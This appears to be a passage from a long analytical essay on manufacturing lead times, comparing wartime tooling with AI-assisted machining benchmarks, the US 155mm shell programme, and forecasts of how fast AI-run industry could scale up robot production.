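Here *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster, 0.25 in the example, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If design becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 9.3 months. If design becomes infinitely fast, the total is 9 months, only about nine days less, so speeding up design beyond ten times saves little more time unless something else changes too.

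The time saved by speeding up design and planning depends heavily on their share of the lead time. If they took half of the twelve months, making them instant would save six months. That might be realistic for a firm copying a complicated aircraft from poor drawings, but a firm that needed one big press and already had the plans would save almost nothing.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Factories started making fixtures before all the drawings were finished, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Suppose a factory needs 600 fixtures. Its designers release 100 drawings a month, and its tool room makes 100 fixtures a month, starting when the first batch of drawings arrives. Design takes six months, and the tool room finishes the last fixture after seven. If a computer produced all 600 drawings on the first day, the tool room would still need six months.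 The computer would therefore save one month in seven, whereas treating design and making as consecutive six-month stages would predict a saving of half the time.

A more serious weakness is that the formula is too pessimistic when better thinking removes physical steps. *Arc‐Welded Aircraft Jigs and Fixtures* (1944) describes how welding could eliminate expensive machining from the making of aircraft jigs. A toolmaker could presumably build the frame from ordinary steel sections and machine only the points that had to be accurate, so the jig would need less milling even though the milling machines ran no faster.

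Standard parts saved both mental and physical work. If ten firms use the same pulley, nine of them don't need to design, make, wait for or correct a mould. In 1939 the Society of British Aircraft Constructors began agreeing on common designs for small components such as pulleys and bulb holders, and by 1946 it had standardised about 3,000 items, including pilots' seats. Where tooling was expensive, as with plastic mouldings, the society sometimes bought it and spread the cost over everyone's orders.

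Replanning can have the same effect today. *Hand in Hand* (Gibson, 2026), an article for the engine maker GE Aerospace, describes Electro Methods, a Connecticut supplier where parts on one line used to travel two and a half miles and move between buildings ten times. After some of its staff attended a GE Aerospace training session on efficient production, the supplier cut the route to about a tenth of its length. This is a company's account of its own success, but the distance is easy to measure.

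### What has changed since 1943

The biggest change is numerical control, in which motors move a machine tool according to a program. In 1952, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions punched on paper tape. A wartime router operator cut a wing rib by following a plywood template, but a modern machine follows a computer file, so nobody has to make the template.

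Many machines also change their own cutters, so one machine can mill, drill and bore a part while a single fixture holds it. A factory therefore needs fewer fixtures and fewer kinds of machine. It is probably less likely today than in 1941 that a factory would receive 95 per cent of its equipment and still produce almost nothing. The risk remains for specialised equipment such as gear grinders and forging presses, because a general-purpose machining centre cannot do their work fast enough to be useful.

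Programming added new mental work. The programmer chooses the operations, cutters and speeds, and decides which way up to hold the part and how often to turn it over. Computer-aided manufacturing software calculates the path of each cutter.

3D printers can make light drill guides, holding blocks and checking fixtures from a computer model, often overnight and without a toolmaker. Plastic tooling wears and bends, so it is a poor choice for gripping a forging under a heavy cut. Printed metal is stronger, but a printed die usually still needs machining where accuracy matters.

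Some aircraft assemblies now need far less fixed tooling. Numerically controlled machines can place rivet holes accurately enough that many parts can be aligned by matching their holes, a method wartime firms tried with little success. Laser instruments can check the position of the other parts. This matters more for aircraft than for cars. According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry, carmakers used heavier materials that were easier to align, so they put most of their tooling into producing parts, whereas aircraft makers needed expensive assembly tooling for each basic design.

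Dedicated tooling is still common. Electro Methods uses thousands of tools designed for its production lines, and GE Aerospace committed $100 million to tooling, dies and fixtures at its suppliers for 2026. Buildings can also be slow. Electro Methods broke ground on a 60,000-square-foot extension in 2018 and opened it in 2025, though the slump in air travel in between may have made it much less urgent.

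### How well AI programs machine tools

AI has improved quickly at writing machining programs. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (mid-2025) reviewed earlier tests of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 wrote more correct cutter paths than GPT-3.5, but it could handle only simple operations such as drilling and needed a lot of help from the user.

By November 2026, general-purpose models could program much harder parts. *MillBill* (2026) tested several systems on 100 parts from a public library of engineering models, 90 of which had to be machined from more than one side. Each system received the shape of the part, the starting block, the material and a list of available cutters. A simulator then ran the program and measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

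In MillBill, a neural network trained to recognise machined features picks out holes, pockets and similar shapes. Conventional software works out which sides the cutters can reach and prepares a standard plan. A small language model then revises the plan's operations, cutters and speeds. The software calculates the cutter paths, simulates the cutting and reports any errors, and the system can retry up to twice. The rival AI agents had to write their own code for the geometry.

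| System | Surface within 0.1 mm (%) | Surface cut too deep (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MillBill | 97.4 | 0.54 |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0 | 4.76 |
| MillBill's language model, writing its own code | 7.9 | 38.99 |

Most of MillBill's score clearly came from its geometry software. Its language model alone scored less than the 10.6 per cent that an uncut block would have earned, and adding it to the software raised the score by less than half a percentage point. GPT-6 Astra's result is in some ways more impressive, because it had no such software, a budget of $2 a part and no feedback on its programs. MillBill scored 95.6 per cent on its first attempt, so more than half of its lead came from correcting its mistakes. When the test required the surface to be within 0.05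 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead.

MillBill averaged 16 minutes per part. A human programmer would probably need hours for a complicated one, so this is close to the "almost instant" thinking in the twelve-month example.

The scores measure how much of a part's surface was within tolerance, not how many parts were usable. A part with 97 per cent of its surface within tolerance can still be scrap if the rest includes the seat for a bearing. The tolerance was also loose for engine work. The Cheetah cylinder's bore had to be within about 0.013 mm of its intended diameter.

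More importantly for tooling, the simulator did not model how to hold the part. It also left out cutter bending, vibration and wear. A program that worked in the simulator could therefore fail on a real machine because the clamp was in the way or the part sprang out of shape. Wartime toolmakers spent much of their time solving these problems.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CNCGEN*, trained a system on about 50,000 artificial machining examples and tested it on 800 records of real jobs, which experts had chosen from more than 2,000. On artificial test parts, the system left about 4 per cent of the metal it should have removed. That rose to 18 per cent on the real parts, where it had particular trouble with narrow chamfers and overlapping pockets. The test again relied on simulation, and its 4 mm grid was far too coarse to show whether a part would fit an engine.

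### Fixtures, assembly and schedules

AI research has produced much less on fixture design. A machining fixture usually has locators, which stop the part from moving in particular directions, and clamps, which press it against them. Clamps that press too hard distort the part, and it springs back to the wrong shape when released. *Numerical shape and topology optimization of regions supporting the boundary conditions* (2025) searches mathematically for the arrangement of clamps and locators that distorts the part least. *Fabrica* (2025) automatically designs trays with shaped cavities that hold parts ready for a robot to pick up, which is less demanding than holding steel still against a milling cutter.

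*OfficeTown* (2026) includes a test closer to a tool designer's ordinary work. An AI agent gets 39 files about a part and has to design two substantially different clamping fixtures, with editable models, calculations and a technical note. The files don't make clear whether the part's pin holes can be used to locate it, and a good designer should notice this gap instead of guessing. Assessors mark the design against 18 criteria. But the load and friction figures are invented, and nobody has to build the fixture or machine a part in it. A high score would therefore be good evidence about the design stage but only weak evidence about the trials that follow.

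Automated planning of assembly order is further along. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) takes a digital model of a product apart in a physics simulator to find a workable order for putting it together. On 136 products of 5 to 30 parts, its planning method cut estimated robot assembly time by 35 per cent. An airframe has thousands of parts, many of them flexible, so the saving might not carry over. But a system that detects parts that can't go together before anyone makes the tooling could prevent a great deal of correction.

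AI can also help reduce waiting caused by poor scheduling. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), AI agents built computer models of a factory's production system. Planners can use such models to find queues before they move any equipment. One run took 97 minutes and cost about $25. When checking its own model, each agent found between two and five real faults, such as two jobs booked into the same repair area. The instructions also contained a mistake about the route work took through the factory. After the researchers corrected it, all nine models agreed to within 0.8 per cent.

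Agreement between models is reassuring only if the instructions they share are correct. In 1940, Britain's Machine Tool Control could have run a simulation like this in an afternoon, but it would have had to guess which machines each factory was missing.

### American artillery shells since 2022

The American effort to make more 155-millimetre artillery shells is a good recent test of the physical stages, because a shell is far simpler than an aircraft engine and Congress provided plenty of money after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The main official audit is *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Altman (2026) quotes many of its findings in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. The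 army had raised production from 14,000 rounds a month to 36,000 by March 2026, but its target was 100,000 by October 2025.

The auditors found that shell output was limited by the supply of steel bodies, which other factories fill with explosive, according to Army Times (2026). The army had expected 30,000 bodies a month from a new General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas, but by March 2026 the plant had not made one that met the specification.

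General Dynamics already made shell bodies in Scranton, Pennsylvania, by shaping hot steel in forging presses. The equipment it chose for Mesquite, from the Turkish company Repkon, added a machine that spins the steel and squeezes it into shape. ProPublica reports that the same machines were supposed to make shells of several sizes, and that Repkon had a production line available. That line was for the older M107 shell, which is made from a different steel and is slightly shorter and lighter than the newer M795. The army knew that adapting the line was risky but expected it to be faster than obtaining new equipment for the M795.

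The army issued the first order in November 2022 and the plant opened in May 2024, 18 months later. Trial and correction then took up at least the next 22 months without success:

22 ÷ (18 + 22) = 55 per cent of the time from the first order to March 2026

This stage took only an eighth of the time in the twelve-month example, which shows how misleading an average can be when the process is new. If design and planning had taken half of the 18 months before the plant opened, making them instant would have let it open, and presumably run into trouble, nine months sooner.

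ProPublica interviewed 36 people and reviewed internal documents to find out what went wrong. The spinning machine often cracked the steel, the presses misshaped nearly every shell, and robots soaked in oil caught fire while moving hot metal. Many of the sources were anonymous, and General Dynamics says the reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances". But the army accepted the audit's finding that the plant had produced no acceptable parts.

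Better planning might have prevented much of the cracking in the steel, though thinking faster would not have fixed it. Former officials told ProPublica that the army never required General Dynamics to make an acceptable M795 on Repkon's equipment before approving the deal. The army replied that formal testing had to wait until all the machinery was installed. That may be true of a whole production line, but Repkon could presumably have tried the correct steel on one machine in Turkey. A few weeks of physical trials there in 2022 might have avoided years of trials in Texas.

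General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like those in Scranton. It has also hired Deterrence, a three-year-old company, to add AI to the plant. This baffled ProPublica's former workers, who thought the machinery had to work before software could improve it.

The replacement also gives a rough idea of current delivery times. A dealer may have a small standard machine tool in stock, but manufacturers generally build large presses to order. General Dynamics announced its new plan in June 2026 and expects to start production in 2027, so it is allowing 7 to 18 months to obtain, install and test the machines in an existing building. In 1939 a specialised machine tool could take up to two years to deliver. The comparison is crude, and the company's earlier forecasts for Mesquite were wrong, but delivery of heavy equipment does not seem to have sped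 up nearly as much as design.

In March 2026, the army's production was 64,000 rounds a month below its goal. The Mesquite plant was supposed to contribute 30,000, so it explains less than half of the shortfall. The other three plants making shell bodies should eventually reach 71,000 a month, about twice the army's output of rounds in March. One of the newer plants, in Ontario, can make 15,000, according to the U.S. Army's *JPEO Armaments & Ammunition cuts ribbon on new 155mm metal parts facility*. That is slightly more than total American output before the invasion.

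The army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. It now hopes to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite, which would bring the monthly total to 91,000. Unless it finds another source, about a third of its filling capacity will go unused.

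## Whether an AI-run effort could tool up faster

Some forecasters think that an effort like the American shell programme, run by very capable AI instead of people, could turn a working prototype into millions of machines within a year or two. They often cite the Second World War as evidence that industry can change that quickly. Others expect it to take decades. The two groups mostly argue about robots, because robots could replace the workers that wartime factories ran short of and then help build more factories.

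### Forecasts from one year to twenty

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that tries to forecast how AI will develop, has one of the fastest schedules. In the story, the American and Chinese governments both rely on superintelligent AI by mid-2028. They create special economic zones and waive most regulations there. Trillions of dollars go into the zones, and large numbers of people who have lost their jobs build factories there, with the AI instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

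Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes more conservative assumptions about technology. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can do all human work, including physical work through robots, but that factories keep using the methods of 2017. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, models the transition from today's economy to an automated one.

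In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, ask how ordinary managers and engineers would respond if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027. They leave out superintelligence and robots that build robots.

The widest disagreement is between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* when AI could run its own mines, factories and repair shops without any people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

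| Forecast | Starting point | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligent AI in mid-2028 | A million new robots a month by the end of 2028 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Full automation with existing methods | About 20 million robots by year 4 and hundreds of millions by year 8, if plants run day and night |
| Denain and Rivière | A jump in demand at the end of 2027 | 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million |
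| Lee | A prototype with all the physical abilities of a person | 100 million to a billion robots after 10 to 20 years |

The different starting points explain much of the disagreement. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If production doubled every year after that, the total built would reach 100 million in 2037, which is within Lee's range for a robot that already works. Lee and the optimists therefore disagree more about when a good enough robot will exist than about how fast factories could copy it.

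*My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. The AI 2027 scenario's main argument is about limits on AI progress, so its forecast of very rapid AI improvement could be correct even if its forecast about factories is wrong.

### How quickly machines can make machines

Suppose each dollar's worth of machinery in a group of factories produces *a* dollars' worth of new machinery a year, after paying for materials and energy. The owners put a share *s* of that output back into the same factories, and a share *w* of the existing machinery wears out each year. If new machinery starts work at once:

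growth rate = *a* × *s* − *w*

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

(The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The two sets of assumptions below are invented.

| | Fast | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New machinery per dollar of machinery per year (*a*) | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Share reinvested (*s*) | 80% | 50% |
| Wear per year (*w*) | 10% | 10% |
| Growth rate per year | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Doubling time | 12 months | 4.6 years |

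On the slow assumptions, reinvesting 80 per cent would cut the doubling time to 2.3 years, while doubling each machine's output instead would cut it to 1.7 years. AI could raise output by running machines through the night and scrapping fewer parts. The reinvested share depends more on owners and governments than on AI, because customers have to go without whatever the factories keep for themselves.

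British machine tool builders received only about one machine in 70 from the government's scheme. At that share, the stock of machinery shrinks by nearly 9 per cent a year even in the fast column. The builders grew because other industries supplied workshops and workers.

Wear could also be much higher than 10 per cent a year. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up*, an estimate of how many robots converted car factories could make, compared a robot with a car that runs 20 hours a day. Such a car would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with about 45,000 for an ordinary American car, and would probably need two new engines and three new transmissions. If wear rose to 50 per cent a year, the fast doubling time would lengthen from 12 months to 2.3 years. At 80 per cent, all of the factories' output would go to replacing what broke.

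New machinery also takes time to build and install. If the factories wait *L* years between paying for a machine and using it:

growth rate = *a* × *s* × e^(−growth rate × *L*) − *w*

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found by trial and error. Waiting slows a fast-growing system more than a slow-growing one. In the fast case, a one-year wait lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to about 20. Doubling each machine's output then shortens it only to 12 months, compared with less than 6 without the wait.

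Binder does a much larger version of this calculation. US government tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses them to find the mix of industries that could grow together fastest if robots and computers did all the work. Allowing for construction time and more expensive minerals and energy, the economy would double in 1.2 years with plants staffed around the clock, or in nine months if no plant ever stopped. In his shorter article, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months if people consume half the output.

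Such results are not unusual. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that growth would rise dramatically once machines could replicate themselves, even if AI did no research. A commenter on a podcast interview with Binder by the research group Forethought wrote that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because the calculation assumes that the robots work.

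The tables also hide the kind of shortage that held up engine makers in 1940. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the machine tool industry needs about 29 days to produce enough to replace its own equipment, whereas solar power needs 1.6 years. Electricity would therefore limit long-run growth well before machine tools did. But the tables measure machine tools in dollars, so a surplus of lathes can offset a shortage of gear grinders on paper. The 29-day figure also excludes the time needed to build each machine, which was six to twelve months in the 1940s.

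Binder adds construction times separately but deliberately omits order backlogs, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls "queue depth". The omission is reasonable for long-run growth, since a backlog delays the start without changing the later rate. But it makes the results a poor guide to the first year or two of a sudden expansion, when a new customer may wait longer for a builder to start its machine than the builder then takes to make it.

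*The AI Industrial Explosion* does not predict an instant boom, however. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output today and would have to reach about 17 per cent in the paper's fastest-growing economy. Because the industries that make machinery and metal start so small, the paper finds that energy production, its best single measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

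### When one part has to come from outside

A system that can make 99 per cent of its parts may be no better off than one that can make half of them. Suppose 1,000 robots can double their number every year, and 10 per cent wear out each year. Every new robot needs a set of precision gears that only an outside supplier can make, and the supplier makes 3,000 sets a year.

| End of year | Robots if the system makes everything | Robots if gears come from outside |
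| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 6,600 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 18,800 |

For two years the shortage has no effect, so it would not show in the early growth. The robot population can never pass 30,000, because at that point all the gears go to replacing worn-out robots. If the supplier expanded by 20 per cent a year, the number of robots would eventually grow at the same rate, however quickly the system could make everything else.

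*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same point in more general terms. Growth keeps accelerating if doubling every input more than doubles output and the economy can make more of every input by reinvesting. If it cannot make more of one input, doubling the others may fail to double output, and growth can slow. The paper lets the economy partly substitute other inputs for the scarce one, whereas a robot cannot move without its gears.

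Gears are a realistic choice for the missing part. A robot's motors spin fast but with little force, so most joints need a reducer, a compact set of gears that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with what a humanoid needs. A fairly basic humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. The supply of screws, sensors and motors would allow between 1.25 million and 4.5 million. Camera makers already produce 7 billion cameras a year.

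The cap of 500,000 is about 30 times current production, and suppliers would respond long before robot makers reached it. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. But making reducers takes accurate gear-cutting and grinding machines, which someone would have to build first. These were among the types of machine that American factories had to multiply fastest during the war.

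Britain's experience with imported machine tools is a less encouraging precedent. More than three years into the war, British builders were still making only about a quarter as many of the imported types as they had planned. AI could probably have shortened the design work, but the builders were also short of skilled workers and busy with other orders.

Where the missing input is human labour, Binder argues that automation can free workers to supply it. If people still had to do one task in 20, automating the other 19 would let production grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. People can change jobs, though not instantly. The argument does not apply to machinery, because lathes freed from other work cannot replace a gear grinder.

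### What the forecasters take from the war

*AI 2027* cites the conversion of car factories to planes and tanks as its main precedent, and guesses that a million superintelligent AIs could do it about five times faster. Car companies made enormous numbers of weapons, but Ford's existing machines covered only about a tenth of what it needed for aircraft engines, and converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about as long as building a new one, roughly 23 months. Doing it five times faster would take under five months, which would require eliminating most of the time that builders spent making special machines.

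The scenario uses a modern car factory as its second precedent. It estimates that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year but probably weighs well under a million tons, and suggests that a robotic economy might similarly reproduce itself in less than a year. The arithmetic is fine, but much of each car arrives at the plant as finished parts or sheet metal. A proper comparison would include the weight of the steel mills, battery plants and tool shops that supply the plant. Cars are also easier to make, per ton, than grinding machines.

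*AI 2027* also mentions insects and algae, which double in weeks or hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report by Forethought, uses fruit flies in the same way. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence. It suggests choosing a particular technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the engineering would take.

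The most exaggerated comparison with the war is in the comments on *How quickly could robots scale up*. One commenter suggested that humanoid production could rise from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years, even under human management, if countries treated robots as they treated aircraft in the war. That is a 100,000-fold increase. American aircraft production rose about 16-fold between 1939 and 1944, although the average aircraft also became heavier. The estimate's author replied that wartime industry "didn't quite achieve" tenfold growth every year, which greatly understates the gap.

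Denain and Rivière use the record more carefully. They find that American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, while tank production grew 2.57-fold and 4.47-fold. At 2.8-fold a year, robot production would rise from 10,000 a year to about 1.7 million in five years. Their forecast depends heavily on today's growth rate, which they admit is an unreliable basis for humanoids because most buyers so far want them for research or publicity.

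Binder's "emergency" figures assume that plants run 24 hours a day, seven days a week, "as in wartime mobilization". Few wartime factories came close to this, and British machine tool builders left most of their machines idle at night. Robots might well do better, since the main obstacle was finding people for the night shift. The assumption cuts the time for the first doubling of energy production from 4.3 years to 2.4, not counting construction delays.

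Binder also finds that reusing existing buildings and equipment would save at most a few months, which fits poorly with *AI 2027*'s emphasis on conversion. He assumes that people keep their present standard of living, so most factories must keep making what they make now, whereas in 1942 the American government stopped car production. Even when he let people put off buying durable goods, the difference was negligible. His model groups the economy into 71 broad sectors, however, which is too coarse to measure the value of a few thousand toolmakers and the right grinding machines.

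American machine tool shipments roughly doubled every year from 1939 to 1942, even though builders still scraped lathe beds by hand. This is probably the best wartime evidence for the fast view, and these forecasters don't use it. But the builders increased output mainly by hiring people and borrowing other firms' workshops, which they could do only once. A robot economy could make its own workers, but it would also have to make many more of its own machines.

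### AI instructions and human hands

An AI-run effort could at first use human workers instead of robots. Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces and following instructions from AI. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse.

AI could give every factory a planning engineer and every beginner an instructor, and the wartime record supports this idea more than most of the others. Britain's travelling squads of machine tool experts could reach only a small fraction of the factories doing war work, and planning engineers were just as scarce. A beginner would still need practice to scrape a lathe bed by hand, but many wartime jobs needed little dexterity once a good fixture held the part.

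Lee doubts that AI would know enough to give the instructions. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take decades to restart the factories, because so much knowledge about particular machines is not written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then because it is profitable, and that capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

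Packard's experience with the Merlin falls roughly halfway between these positions. Packard was one of the best engine makers in America and had drawings, a sample engine and visiting engineers from Rolls-Royce, but it still took more than a year to start production. That is far less than decades. Trial and error also uses machine time and metal, so it cannot speed up as much as reading a textbook can.

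Existing factories have had difficulty adopting AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 to follow manufacturers that had adopted it. At first the manufacturers' productivity fell and half-finished work built up. Those that got through the early losses later tended to grow faster than other firms. The AI of 2021 could not plan a production line, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current systems. But the build-up of half-finished work is a familiar problem, because parts pile up between stages when a factory speeds up one before the next is ready.

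### Buildings, permits and materials

Permission to build matters more in some countries than others. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's Shanghai plant went from breaking ground to trial production in 8 months, while similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Converting an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. In *AI 2027*, governments waive permits, and Binder's later estimates assume that AI eliminates all regulatory delay. The only explanation either gives for how the AI would get officials to agree so quickly is competition between countries, which did work well in 1940.

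Better permits would not have solved the wartime problem. Ford finished its engine plant in eleven months, but new engine plants took on average about twice that long to reach full operation. Tesla took eight months to reach trial cars, and it had already set up a car factory in California.

Material shortages look less serious for a robot programme than they were for bombers. Binder finds that, except for oil, much poorer deposits would barely slow growth, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of American output. However, the wartime aluminium shortage was partly a shortage of presses and rolling mills to shape the metal, which an average for the whole metals industry would not have shown. America took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with massive government funding and growth that Denain and Rivière put at 4.65-fold a year.

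### Designing the product for the machines that exist

Planners can avoid some shortages by changing the product. When the American army needed tank engines in 1941, Chrysler joined five of its six-cylinder car engines into one, so it could make most of the parts on machinery it already had. The combined engine was heavy and complicated and needed a longer tank hull, but Chrysler built thousands.

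AI should be good at this kind of redesign. It could compare thousands of possible robot designs with a list of the idle machines in each factory. If gear grinders were scarce, it might choose larger motors with simpler gears and accept a heavier robot. Denain and Rivière think that making more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would probably require such austere designs. By contrast, Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

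Lee thinks today's robots are far from matching the human hand, which can feel exactly how hard to grip. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook, and that a robot can have a tool bolted to its arm instead of gripping one. In a factory, a fixture that locates a part precisely can also let a crude gripper load it, just as fixtures let wartime beginners do a machinist's work. But this means that less dexterous robots need more tooling. British planners needed 1,000 jigs and fixtures before beginners could make the Oerlikon gun.

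The factories could also choose simpler machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests returning to older methods that used more workers and less equipment, since robots would make labour cheap. It also argues for machines that cost less but wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a trivial part of the total stock for nearly all its life. With these changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. The American government sold surplus machine tools cheaply after the war, which suggests he has a point about durability. However, a lathe has to be rigid to cut accurately, and a flimsy one may not hold the tolerances a reducer requires.

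The Mesquite shell plant shows the risk of relying on available machinery. The army could have ordered the older M107 shell, which suited the machines, but it tried to adapt them to the newer M795. AI might have spotted the risk sooner, but somebody would still have had to test the machines or accept the older shell.

### Mathematical proofs and chip factories

Recent experience with AI seems to support both sides. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But in her debate with Lee, Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips. She thinks TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two.

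The proofs and the code are good evidence that AI can do difficult technical work, and a team of AI agents might now complete much of a bomber's production drawings in weeks. But a computer can quickly run a program or check a formal proof, and a mistake wastes only computing time. Agents working on proofs or code can also try many approaches at once without waiting for a machine tool. A toolmaker, by contrast, has to make a die and press a part to find out whether the die works, and if the steel cracks, the software may not show why.

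The strain on TSMC suggests that money and clever software do not quickly produce more factory capacity. This evidence applies less well to metalworking, because the most advanced chips come from a few companies with extremely expensive clean rooms. Denain and Rivière note that precision reducers need no clean rooms and have tolerances in micrometres, not nanometres. Chipmakers may also be reluctant to expand in case demand collapses, as machine tool builders were in 1940. And because people still run the chip factories, the strain does not show how quickly AI would have expanded them.

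Reducers would make a better test. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under ordinary management. If a manufacturer put AI in charge and grew several times faster than its rivals, that would be real evidence for the fast view, unless it did so by buying the gear grinders its rivals were waiting for.
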